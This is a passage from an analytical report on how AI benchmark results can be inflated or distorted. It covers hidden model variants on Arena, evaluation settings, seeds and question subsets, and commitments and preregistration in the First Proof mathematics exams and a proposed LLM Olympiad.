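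These counts are estimates because a model can be wrong about who made it. In the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the researchers refer only to "one provider" with 27 variants. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than they expected.

Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as its systems could handle. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies such as OpenAI and xAI. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that providers could test several variants, which suggests that the published policy had left this unclear and that a small laboratory could easily have missed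 the opportunity.

### How far the best of many tries overstates quality

A variant's score depends partly on its true strength and partly on luck, meaning which users happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose a company tests several equally good variants, and luck adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each score. The highest score will then overstate that variant's strength by an average of about 1.5σ with 10 variants, 2σ with 27 and 2.2σ with 50.

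Similar variants may share some of this luck. If ρ is the correlation between any two scores, the luck of variant v can be written as

σ(√ρ · F + √(1 − ρ) · ε_v),

where F is common to all the variants and ε_v belongs to one of them. F raises or lowers every score together, so it gives the company nothing to choose between. The expected overstatement therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For 27 variants it is 1.3σ if ρ is 0.56, and 0.6σ if ρ is 0.9.

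Variants on Arena get different users and questions, unlike variants on a fixed test. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimates the correlation between the Arena scores of models from the same provider and finds it close to zero, so 27 variants give a company nearly the full 2σ.

For evenly matched models, σ is about 6 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore score about 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, or 22 after 1,000. Arena similarly estimated 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues reported much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had simply chosen the spread of the simulated scores, which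 determined the result. The objection to the 100-point figure is fair, but real variants also differ in true strength, and a company that can test 27 of them benefits from those differences too.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered the same Cohere model twice under different labels, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly answered that the two results were compatible, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

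Arena sees nothing wrong with a gain that comes from a model's true strength, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. If voters really prefer the chosen variant, new votes will confirm its score, so the score isn't inflated. The score may still mislead someone who treats it as a measure of general ability, since voters may be rewarding long answers and attractive formatting, as they seem to have done with the experimental Llama 4.

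### Unequal access to Arena's data

A company also receives more of Arena users' questions with each private variant it adds. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that runs its models on its own servers sees every question they receive. Under its earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena also gave the makers of unreleased models samples of up to 20% of the votes.

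Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often because users like them. It also objected to the researchers' figure of 8.8% for open models, which left out models with downloadable weights but unpublished training data or code. Arena's own figure was 40.9%. The two sides hardly disagree, because the researchers' estimates for both kinds of open model add up to 38.6%.

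These data could help a company tune its models for Arena, because about 7% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

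| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain that the paper reports. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not improve, so the training seems to have taught the models little beyond how to do well on Arena's kind of question. Arena objected that ArenaHard, which uses an automatic judge and 500 fixed questions, is not the same as Arena. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing existing models, and training aimed at Arena's questions could raise one score more than the other. The experiment shows that Arena data can help considerably, but not how many points a company would gain on the live leaderboard.

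### Arena's rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". Arena gives the provider the results privately, and the provider may withdraw an unreleased model before the test ends. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants.

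Arena has made other rules stricter. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has collected enough new votes. Arena had originally planned this tag only for providers that tested more than 10 variants at once. Since July 2025 it has also given less weight to the most frequent matchups, so that showing some models more than others should not distort the scores. It now also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

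A provider can also offer a model on Arena shortly before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), already contained this rule in the version dated 30 April 2026. The rule addresses the mismatch between the Llama 4 that Meta advertised and the one it released, but not the other 26 variants.

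New votes correct for luck because the company chose its variant before anyone cast them. If Arena combines 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, an error of 13 points shrinks to about 8. If it discards the old votes, the error disappears. Either way, the score attracts the most attention on launch day, before the correction.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Outsiders can't correct a published score for hidden selection because they don't know how many tries were made. Yang and Chen therefore asked how many hidden tries it would take for the correction to erase a published lead.

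They start with the lead of one model over a rival and divide it by its standard error to get a number z. If the two models are equally good and the company made one try, z exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. Now suppose the company tried k variants, all exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best of them achieves a lead of at least z is

E[1 − Φ((z − √r · H) / √(1 − r))^k].

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, r is the correlation between the variants' leads, and H is the luck those leads share. Once H is fixed, the leads are independent, so the kth power is the chance that all of them stay below z. E averages this over the possible values of H. If r is zero, the expression becomes 1 − Φ(z)^k, which is the earlier formula for independent private tries with e = 1 − Φ(z) and N = k.

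The lead survives k tries if this chance is at most 5%. The answer depends on r, which outsiders can't observe, so Yang and Chen report a curve showing the largest acceptable k for each assumed correlation. For 27 variants whose scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's, they obtain these values:

| Correlation between the variants' scores | Lead needed (z) | Equivalent number of independent tries |
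|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

So 27 similar variants may count as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones. Choosing the right row is hard even for someone who has all the variants. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the correlation between versions was 0.90. But a leaderboard that gives each benchmark equal weight gets most of its noise from GSM8K, and the versions differed more in which of those problems they solved, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample.

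They then examined the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked models by their average on six fixed benchmarks. They checked 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked model from a different provider. In 391 cases z was below 1.645, so the claim lacked statistical support even if the provider had tried only once. The median z was 0.17.

Neighbours in a list of nearly 400 models are bound to have similar scores, so a difference of one place usually meant nothing. Models far apart in the list are much easier to distinguish, so the leaderboard may still have separated good models from bad ones.

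Hidden selection could matter only for the other three claims. The third-ranked model's lead is no longer statistically significant if its maker made three or more tries. If the correlation is 0.56, the top model's lead, with a z of 2.61, remains significant after five tries but not after twenty. The second-ranked model's lead remains significant after 27 tries under the Bonferroni correction, which is cautious and requires no assumption about correlation. Yang and Chen took the number 27 from Arena and have no evidence that anyone tested that many private variants for this leaderboard. In the public record, organisations made an average of six submissions each, and 3% made at least 27.

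They also analysed 135,632 public contests from Arena. The top model's lead had a z-score of 2.47, which would be statistically significant for a single try but not after correcting for 27 nearly independent tries. The experimental Llama 4 was in the top ten, but its lead over the next model had a z-score of only 1.0, which is weak evidence that it was better, even without a correction.

The method assumes that the company chose its variants before seeing any results. If it used the first results to build better variants, the calculation no longer applies. This seriously limits the method's use on Arena, which shares conversations with the makers of unreleased models to help them improve.

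### What registering every variant would reveal

Yang and Chen's curve doesn't estimate how many variants a company tried, and no analysis of the published score could, because a score of 1417 may come from a single strong model or from the best of 27 slightly weaker ones. Someone has to record the number of variants during testing.

A company could publish a salted commitment to each variant before Arena showed that variant to any user, and Arena could number the commitments in a public list. At launch, the company would open the commitment for the model it was releasing, and readers would learn that it was, say, number 19 of 27. The other 26 would stay secret. Readers would then know k, the number of variants tested, but not how closely the variants' scores were correlated. If Arena also published all 27 scores, as Singh and colleagues want, statisticians could compare the variants directly,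 but companies might test fewer early versions for fear of embarrassing results.

The register would not count tests that a company ran elsewhere, such as on ArenaHard with an automatic judge. This hardly matters for the problem of luck. A variant that was lucky in those tests is no more likely than any other to be lucky with Arena's voters, so choosing it doesn't inflate its Arena score. But a company could still use such tests to find the variant that best suits the voters' tastes.

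Commitments are also harder to check for models than for constants. Arena reaches most commercial models over the internet and never sees their weights, so it can't tell whether the model that answered its users is the one the company committed to. It would have to compare the outputs of the tested and released versions. Yang and Chen add that a declared number doesn't prove that the company fixed its list of variants before seeing any results, and they suggest that leaderboards also ask for a record of that.

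Arena could publish the most important figure, the number of variants each company has entered, without any cryptography. It knows this number because it runs the tests itself, whereas nobody outside the NSA could count how many seeds the agency tried for its curves. Arena could print the number next to the score on launch day, before new votes can correct for luck. A leaderboard with fixed questions gets no such votes, so the number of tries matters even more there, but its operator sees only the variants that companies choose to submit.

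## Evaluation settings, question subsets and random seeds

A company with only one model to release can still get many different scores for it by changing the evaluation harness's settings, which are at least partly arbitrary. Some of these settings can change which model ranks first.

### What a benchmark leaves open

*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) examines the choices in tests of reasoning models, including the number of attempts, the random seed, the version of the question file, the position of the instructions, the order of the answer options and how the harness splits the model across processors. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources, because a harness that stops a program during a brief surge in memory use can turn a success into a failure.

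Testers have no agreed standard for evaluation settings. According to The Decoder, the research organisation Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries for running benchmarks and found that they use different prompts and temperatures for the same science exam, GPQA Diamond. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. In 2024, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the exam, whereas Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify them, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

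The number of attempts can change a score more than any other setting. If a model solves a task half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 3% chance of succeeding every time. Both measures are legitimate, since a programmer who can check the results needs only one success, while an airline's booking system has to work every time. Readers can't interpret a score without knowing which measure the tester used.

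### One test under 26 settings

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the effect of three such choices. Twelve open models from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings, giving about 1.1 million answers. The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, and each had four options. The models always output their most probable next word, which removed deliberate randomness from their answers.

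Twenty-four of the settings combine four prompts with six orders of the options. In these settings, a program looks for a letter or digit in the model's reply. The other two settings use likelihood scoring, which is the default in some widely used harnesses and needs no reply from the model. The harness calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

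Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 89% under one setting and 31% under another, when guessing would give 25%. Four models came first under at least one setting:

| Prompt or scoring method | Settings | Winner | Winning score | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options labelled A. B. C. D. | 6 | Gemma 4 31B | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Options labelled (A) (B) (C) (D) | 6 | Gemma 4 31B | 81–82% | 187–240 |
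| Options labelled 1. 2. 3. 4. | 6 | Qwen3 14B | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| "Read carefully" instruction, A) B) C) D) | 6 | Gemma 4 31B (4), Qwen3 14B (2) | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| Likelihood, question alone | 1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 1 |
| Likelihood, with the word "Question:" | 1 | Mixtral 8x7B | 61% | 3 |

Gemma and Qwen won 24 of the 26 settings between them, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. Parupudi treats the order of the top two models under likelihood scoring as a matter of chance, and Mixtral's win disappears if TruthfulQA is left out. The win is therefore unremarkable, but Mixtral's rise to the top two is still remarkable because it came eleventh of twelve under the reference setting, which uses plain letters and the original order.

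The 16-to-8 count depends on how Parupudi built the grid. Changing the order of the options never changed the winner under three of the four prompts, so the 24 settings amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests. If the grid had had two prompts with digits and only one with plain or bracketed letters, Qwen would probably have won most of the settings.

The low scores are a poor measure of the models' knowledge. Likelihood scoring doesn't present the four options together, which makes a question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" hard to answer. Parupudi accepts that some readers will consider this method unsuitable for chat models and ignore the two settings that use it. Without those settings, there are only two winners, but results still vary a great deal across the others. With digit labels and one particular order, Gemma 4 31B came third or lower and scored less than 53%. Parupudi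 has not yet separated wrong answers from replies that the program couldn't parse, so some of that drop may come from replies that didn't follow the expected format.

A company could gain little by picking the setting that best suits its own model. For ten of the twelve models, the best score was less than two points above the score under the reference setting. The company could gain much more by picking a setting that lowers its rivals' scores. Mixtral scored 63% under the reference setting, but it ranked first under a setting where it scored only 61%, because most of its rivals' scores fell much further. The comparison would look fair, because the company could test every model under the same setting.

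Parupudi also argues that the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard depends on unstable questions. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 settings or wrong under all 26. On the questions that were stable for both models, five of the eleven neighbouring pairs gave identical results, and four differed on a single question. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions that Gemma 4 31B got right under every setting made up only 4% of the total, so keeping only stable questions removes nearly all those that might show a difference. Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally good, or that these effects would be the same size for the leading commercial models or for tests that aren't multiple-choice.

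### Rigid marking and unusual punctuation

In Parupudi's study, the scoring method mattered most. When only the order of the options changed, the models gave the right answer under every order for an average of 60% of questions. The average was 40% when only the prompt changed and 31% when only the scoring method changed, even though the study used just three versions of the scoring method.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, go further and attribute much of the apparent effect of wording to crude scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across prompts of 28 points with likelihood scoring, but only half a point when another language model judged the written answers. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four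 open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognised equivalent formulas gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

Prompt wording still mattered somewhat. When people graded a sample of the answers, 27% of the questions had at least one prompt that changed whether the model was right. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%.

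*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much the measured effect of prompt wording can depend on marking. Four prompts for MMLU gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the result, measured as variance. A fifth prompt did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so the harness cut off many replies before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt. Including it and marking the unfinished replies wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%.

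Punctuation can have a similar effect. Many tests show the model a few worked examples before the real question, and the harness puts a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator and changed nothing else. The gap between the best and worst separator on MMLU was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the separator, the researchers could rank any of the three models first. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

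These gaps are between the best and worst separators. GPT-4o's average over all the separators was 69%, and the question mark alone accounted for more than half of the variance. Few testers would separate examples with a question mark, so a company that did so would need to justify the choice. Su and colleagues found that a line break works well, and that specifying the separator in the prompt makes a model's scores more stable.

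### Judges and hidden measurement error

Using a language model to mark answers avoids rigid matching, but the tester must choose a judge and write its instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends measuring how sensitive a judge is to its own prompt before relying on it. Messing found that the choice of judge can matter more than any other factor. Three models judged 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, the industry body that paid Messing's salary. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall safety score, while the wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

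An ordinary margin of error leaves all this out. If a test uses N questions, V prompts and M judges, the variance of its average score is roughly

σ²(questions)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M,

plus terms for combinations, such as a judge who is strict only about certain questions. Adding questions reduces the first term but not the next two. In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the full ones, so the true uncertainty was two to three times what a reader would have been told.

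More data can make a margin of error more misleading. Messing had three judges each assess 4,676 Chatbot Arena contests with five prompts, then simulated testers who used only one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 contests, the testers' 95% confidence intervals had narrowed around one judge's verdict and contained the average of all 15 judge-prompt combinations only 78% of the time.

Safety conclusions can also depend on how answers are marked. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 tests on six leading models. In a smaller experiment, replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones raised the measured score by 5 points on a bias test and 20 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A judge marked the open answers, so the gap reflects the marking as well as the format. If Gringras had detected refusals with a keyword search instead of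 a judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been false, reversed or exaggerated.

### Which questions go into the test

Even with the settings fixed, a tester can change the ranking by changing the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, which combines 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions and labels each question by subject and the skill it requires. The paper simulates 100 tests of 1,000 questions under each of four rules. The first rule draws questions at random, the second balances the subjects, the third copies the mix of subjects in Chatbot Arena, and the fourth copies the mix in MixEval, a benchmark designed to resemble users' real queries.

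A model's accuracy differed by an average of 3.4 points between the most and least favourable rules in English, and by 5 points in Korean. Chance shifts the score on a single set of 1,000 questions by about 1.5 points, but 100 repetitions should average most of that out, so nearly all of the difference comes from the mix of questions. The ranking of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between science questions and questions about art and sports.

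None of the four mixes is the correct one. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the questions on Chatbot Arena but more than half of those in MMLU, and both are presented as measures of general ability. For a hypothetical legal chatbot, the researchers chose only legal questions that required reasoning and a written answer, and a different model came first than on the balanced test. A law firm would have a good reason to prefer that mix, but a developer could also choose it because its model happened to do well on it.

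Shorter tests give more room to pick a setting that puts a particular model first. Developers often cut a benchmark down to the 100 or so questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. When Parupudi did this, an average of 5.7 models came first under some setting, compared with 5.1 for 100 random questions and 4 for the full set. Only 36 questions were clearly among the best 100, and 102 tied for the other 64 places. An earlier version of the analysis broke the tie by file order, and Parupudi later could not reproduce its result. The published version averages over 200 random tie-breaks. It also repeats the analysis with eight seeds, and the seed used for the headline figures is the least favourable of the eight to Parupudi's argument.

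### Seeds that matter and seeds that don't

Some tests hardly depend on the seed. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates puzzles in which a model should withdraw a conclusion when a new fact defeats it. For example, someone who assumes that a bird can fly should withdraw that conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. The paper tested eight models on fresh puzzles generated from 20 seeds and found no significant differences between seeds for any model. About 95% of the variation in scores came from differences that persisted across seeds, such as one model being better than another.

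That percentage is high partly because the models differed so much. On the main test, the weakest averaged 46% and several exceeded 70%. For five of the eight models, the standard deviation between seeds was less than 4% of the score. That could still mean three points on a score of 80%, enough for two closely matched models to swap ranks. The seed test also used only the easy puzzles.

Results on the same benchmark were much more sensitive to the order of two questions than to the seed. After each new fact in DERELAB, the model is asked whether the conclusion still holds and whether the fact strengthened or weakened it. One version of Gemma 4 handled contradicting facts as well as confirming ones, so it seemed free of confirmation bias. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the questions, it did 26 points worse on the contradicting facts, which checking only the seeds would not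 have revealed.

Chance matters more when a model works through a long task, because a small early difference can send it down another path. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The score from a single run through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, publishing the best of ten runs would add about 2.3 points to the score on average. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by the same team's calculations, detecting a real improvement of two points takes about 9 runs, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

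There is also some evidence that developers don't exploit this freedom much. Epoch AI compared leading models' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own measurements and found no significant differences. But that exam has only 198 questions, so an exaggeration of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Fixing one choice or reporting them all

Fixing a choice in advance, by a rule or with a randomness beacon, prevents redrawing, but the result still depends on a single setting, which may be unrepresentative. If a beacon had picked one of Parupudi's 26 settings, Gemma 4 31B would have had a 62% chance of winning, Qwen3 14B a 31% chance and Mixtral a 4% chance. A ranking with Mixtral first would have been a poor guide to the models, even though the tester could show that the setting was not hand-picked.

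The alternative is to report results under every defensible setting, which social scientists call multiverse analysis. *IPMAN* (2026) uses a definition in which researchers test a single hypothesis with every method of processing and analysing the data that they consider justifiable. Somebody still has to decide which methods are justifiable, as with the procedures for deriving elliptic curves, but readers can see the list of methods and object to it.

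Averaging over settings also reduces what a company can gain from hidden model variants. In Messing's simulation on the Chatbot Arena data, publishing the best of 27 equally good variants added 56 points to the score when one judge used one prompt, but 32 when three judges used five prompts each. With as many votes as a typical model has at launch, Messing projects gains of 41 and 7 points respectively for the same two setups.

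Reporting every combination of settings can be expensive. Running 26 settings is affordable when each multiple-choice answer takes a few words, but running SWE-bench Verified 36 times takes 18,000 attempts per model. Reporting only some of the combinations often gives most of the benefit. On the safety benchmark, Messing calculated that using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost of the simplest test. Using every combination eight times each would cut it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much.

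Random seeds are best fixed in advance. An early version of MLPerf's *Inference rules*, which cover tests of how fast computers run AI models, gave every competitor the same seed and announced it a week before the deadline. Taking the seed from a randomness beacon would also have prevented the organisers from choosing one that favoured someone. For long tasks, one seed isn't enough, but the tester can generate ten from a single beacon value and publish the average and spread of the results. Outsiders may not be able to reproduce each run exactly, because results vary so much even at temperature zero, but they can check that the average is plausible.

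A beacon can also set the order of the answer options, shuffling them separately for each question. Averaging over several orders further reduces the effect of the order, but according to *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026), this only averages a model's preference for certain positions and doesn't correct it.

For subsets, the two remedies work best together. As in the earlier chemistry exam example, the author can justify each subject's share and use a beacon to choose the questions within each subject. Publishing a score for each subject also lets readers apply their own weights. A tester who can use the whole pool doesn't need to choose a subset.

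The author should give reasons for scoring rules, as for pass marks, and report the results under the main alternatives. This often takes little work, since a tester who has saved the models' replies can mark them again without rerunning the models. Gringras listed 29 choices in the design and analysis of the safety study, and planned to repeat the main analysis under 18 combinations of them and a broader analysis under 384.

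*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) applies this kind of check to a study of how consistently eight models describe the structure of a prompt. Some prompts had been tested more than once, and the choice between two equally reasonable rules for combining the results changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved the headline result by 7 points. The worst model stayed last in 99% of simulated repetitions, but the top model stayed first in only 68%. Within ten weeks, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, so nobody could repeat the whole study. Sarkar could still test the conclusions because the original outputs had been saved.

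## First Proof and the preregistration of evaluations

A tester who picks the questions, settings or pass mark after seeing some results can favour one outcome, even unintentionally. Testers can guard against this by fixing these choices beforehand and leaving evidence of the date. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did part of this for First Proof, an exam for AI systems, by posting the exam's encrypted answers online. Other researchers have proposed similar precautions for whole contests, AI judges and pass marks, but few testers have adopted them.

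### The February 2026 experiment

AI companies had been announcing mathematical results that outsiders found hard to assess. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the eleven, complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that almost all the papers on the subject came from the companies that make the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said. Models also tended to find forgotten proofs in the literature and present them as new.

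In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own research. They had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each, and had never put the proofs online or presented them in a talk. They published the questions and the encrypted answers on 5 February and released the key on 13 February. In between, anyone could try the questions with any AI system. They asked entrants for full transcripts but had no formal grading scheme, and they said that the exam was not yet a benchmark.

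In the organisers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs for all ten questions. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, only the proofs for questions 9 and 10 were correct, and a nearly identical proof for question 9 already existed. A sketch of the proof for question 1 had also survived in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps.

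OpenAI entered an unreleased model that it was still training, and at first believed that six of its ten proofs were probably right. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it withdrew one and gave the other five a high chance of being correct. Its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand some proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of a few attempts for some questions. The model also changed during the week, solving questions 9 and 10 early on, then 6 and later 4 after more training. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

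The February scores are now only of historical interest, because by October 2026 an AI system could solve nine out of ten new research problems without human help.

### What the sealed answers proved

The encrypted file was evidence that the organisers had their answers by 5 February and didn't adjust them after seeing the entries. But this holds only if the encryption binds its author to one text, as a commitment does, and some kinds of encryption don't. In the simplest kind, the one-time pad, the author combines a message m with an equally long random key k to get the file

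c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. To pretend later that the file contained a different message m′ of the same length, the author just releases the key k′ = c ⊕ m′. AES-GCM, a method that protects much of the traffic on the web, has a milder form of this weakness. Someone who plans ahead can construct a file that opens as two different documents under two different keys. Publishing a salted hash of the unencrypted answers would remove the problem.

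Abouzaid and colleagues don't name the encryption scheme they used. This hardly mattered in their case, because a theorem is true or false whatever its author later claims, and experts can check the proof. Swapping the sealed text for another would be more useful to someone who had sealed a forecast, or an answer key that depends on judgement.

The file didn't show how the organisers had chosen the questions. They had tested models from Google and OpenAI on about 20 candidates before choosing ten, so they knew how the models did on them. They did publish their criteria. For example, the AI's answer must not have uncovered an earlier solution unknown to the authors, and nobody could contribute more than one question. But such rules can allow many different exams. If ten people had each offered two suitable questions, the organisers could have set any of 2^10, or 1,024, exams. Nothing suggests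 that they were aiming for a particular score, but outsiders can't tell how the models would have done on the rejected questions.

The sealed file also wasn't enough to determine who had passed. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself. Sealing the answers doesn't establish when the entrants did their work either. An entrant who wants to show that a proof wasn't based on the official answer has to publish a hash of the proof before the key is released.

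### The organisers take over the testing

For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, built by academic teams, that call publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions in June, and at least two read each one. The referees saw animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

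The organisers had again tried the candidate problems on AI models first. None of those models solved any of the ten problems in the exam, and the organisers dropped two other candidates after the models' answers pointed to results in the literature that made those problems easy. This screening keeps out trivial questions, but it also makes the exam harder for the models used in the screening than for others. The organisers did not screen with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI didn't offer it on terms that ruled out storing the questions, but they did screen with closely related models.

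Each problem's author also had to preregister a statement about the proof's novelty, strategy and difficulty. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had recently proved. He wrote that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its proof into a different setting. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his earlier proof, and several solutions borrowed his wording without citing him. Because he wrote the statement beforehand, readers can see that this was the less impressive of the two outcomes he had described.

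The authors' estimates of difficulty were sometimes a poor guide to what AI could do. Larry Guth had probably spent two weeks on his problem, working on it a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about randomly disturbed equations had taken three specialists four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

The organisers published these statements with the results on 10 June, so the publication date doesn't prove that they predate the tests. Posting a hash of the statements before the tests would have proved that.

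First Proof (2026) held a third round in October and deducted marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a bad one. ProofCouncil, an academic harness, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that ProofCouncil uses, solved seven by itself for $36. Humanize, a harness built on the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that these counts treat a problem as solved if the referees' average score for correctness was at least 0.5. By that measure, the harness MerLean solved four problems and Anthropic's Siege solved three. The chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege submitted nothing for some problems. The counts treat a missing answer like a wrong one, although the scoring rules were designed to distinguish them. The problems and the scoring had both changed since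 June, so comparing the two rounds doesn't reliably measure progress.

First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it tests. It says that the money doesn't pay its editorial board, and it publishes the solutions, referee reports, code and logs, which would make favouritism easier to spot. But once the solutions are public, the same problems can't reliably test later systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports attempts at the June problems by another system, whose developers had turned off web search. That keeps the system from looking up the answers, but not from using any that its model learned in training.

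### A sealed contest for language models

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, March 2026) proposes a similar contest for language tasks in general. Entrants would know the time limits, answer formats and scoring rules in advance, but not the problems or even the types of problem. They would submit finished models before seeing any tasks. The organisers would test every model with the same harness, then publish the tasks, the harness and the scoring code.

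Cruz and Aji cite an experiment that shows why fresh questions matter. Researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to resemble those in GSM8K, which models may have seen in training, and the accuracy of some models was up to 13% lower on the new problems.

Freezing the models in advance limits hidden selection, because luck on earlier tests doesn't carry over to unseen questions. The organisers would also have to enforce a limit of one entry per company.

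The organisers would publish a hash of an encrypted archive to show that nobody had altered the tasks. As with First Proof's answers, a salted hash of the unencrypted tasks would be safer, since committing to an encrypted file doesn't necessarily commit the organisers to its contents.

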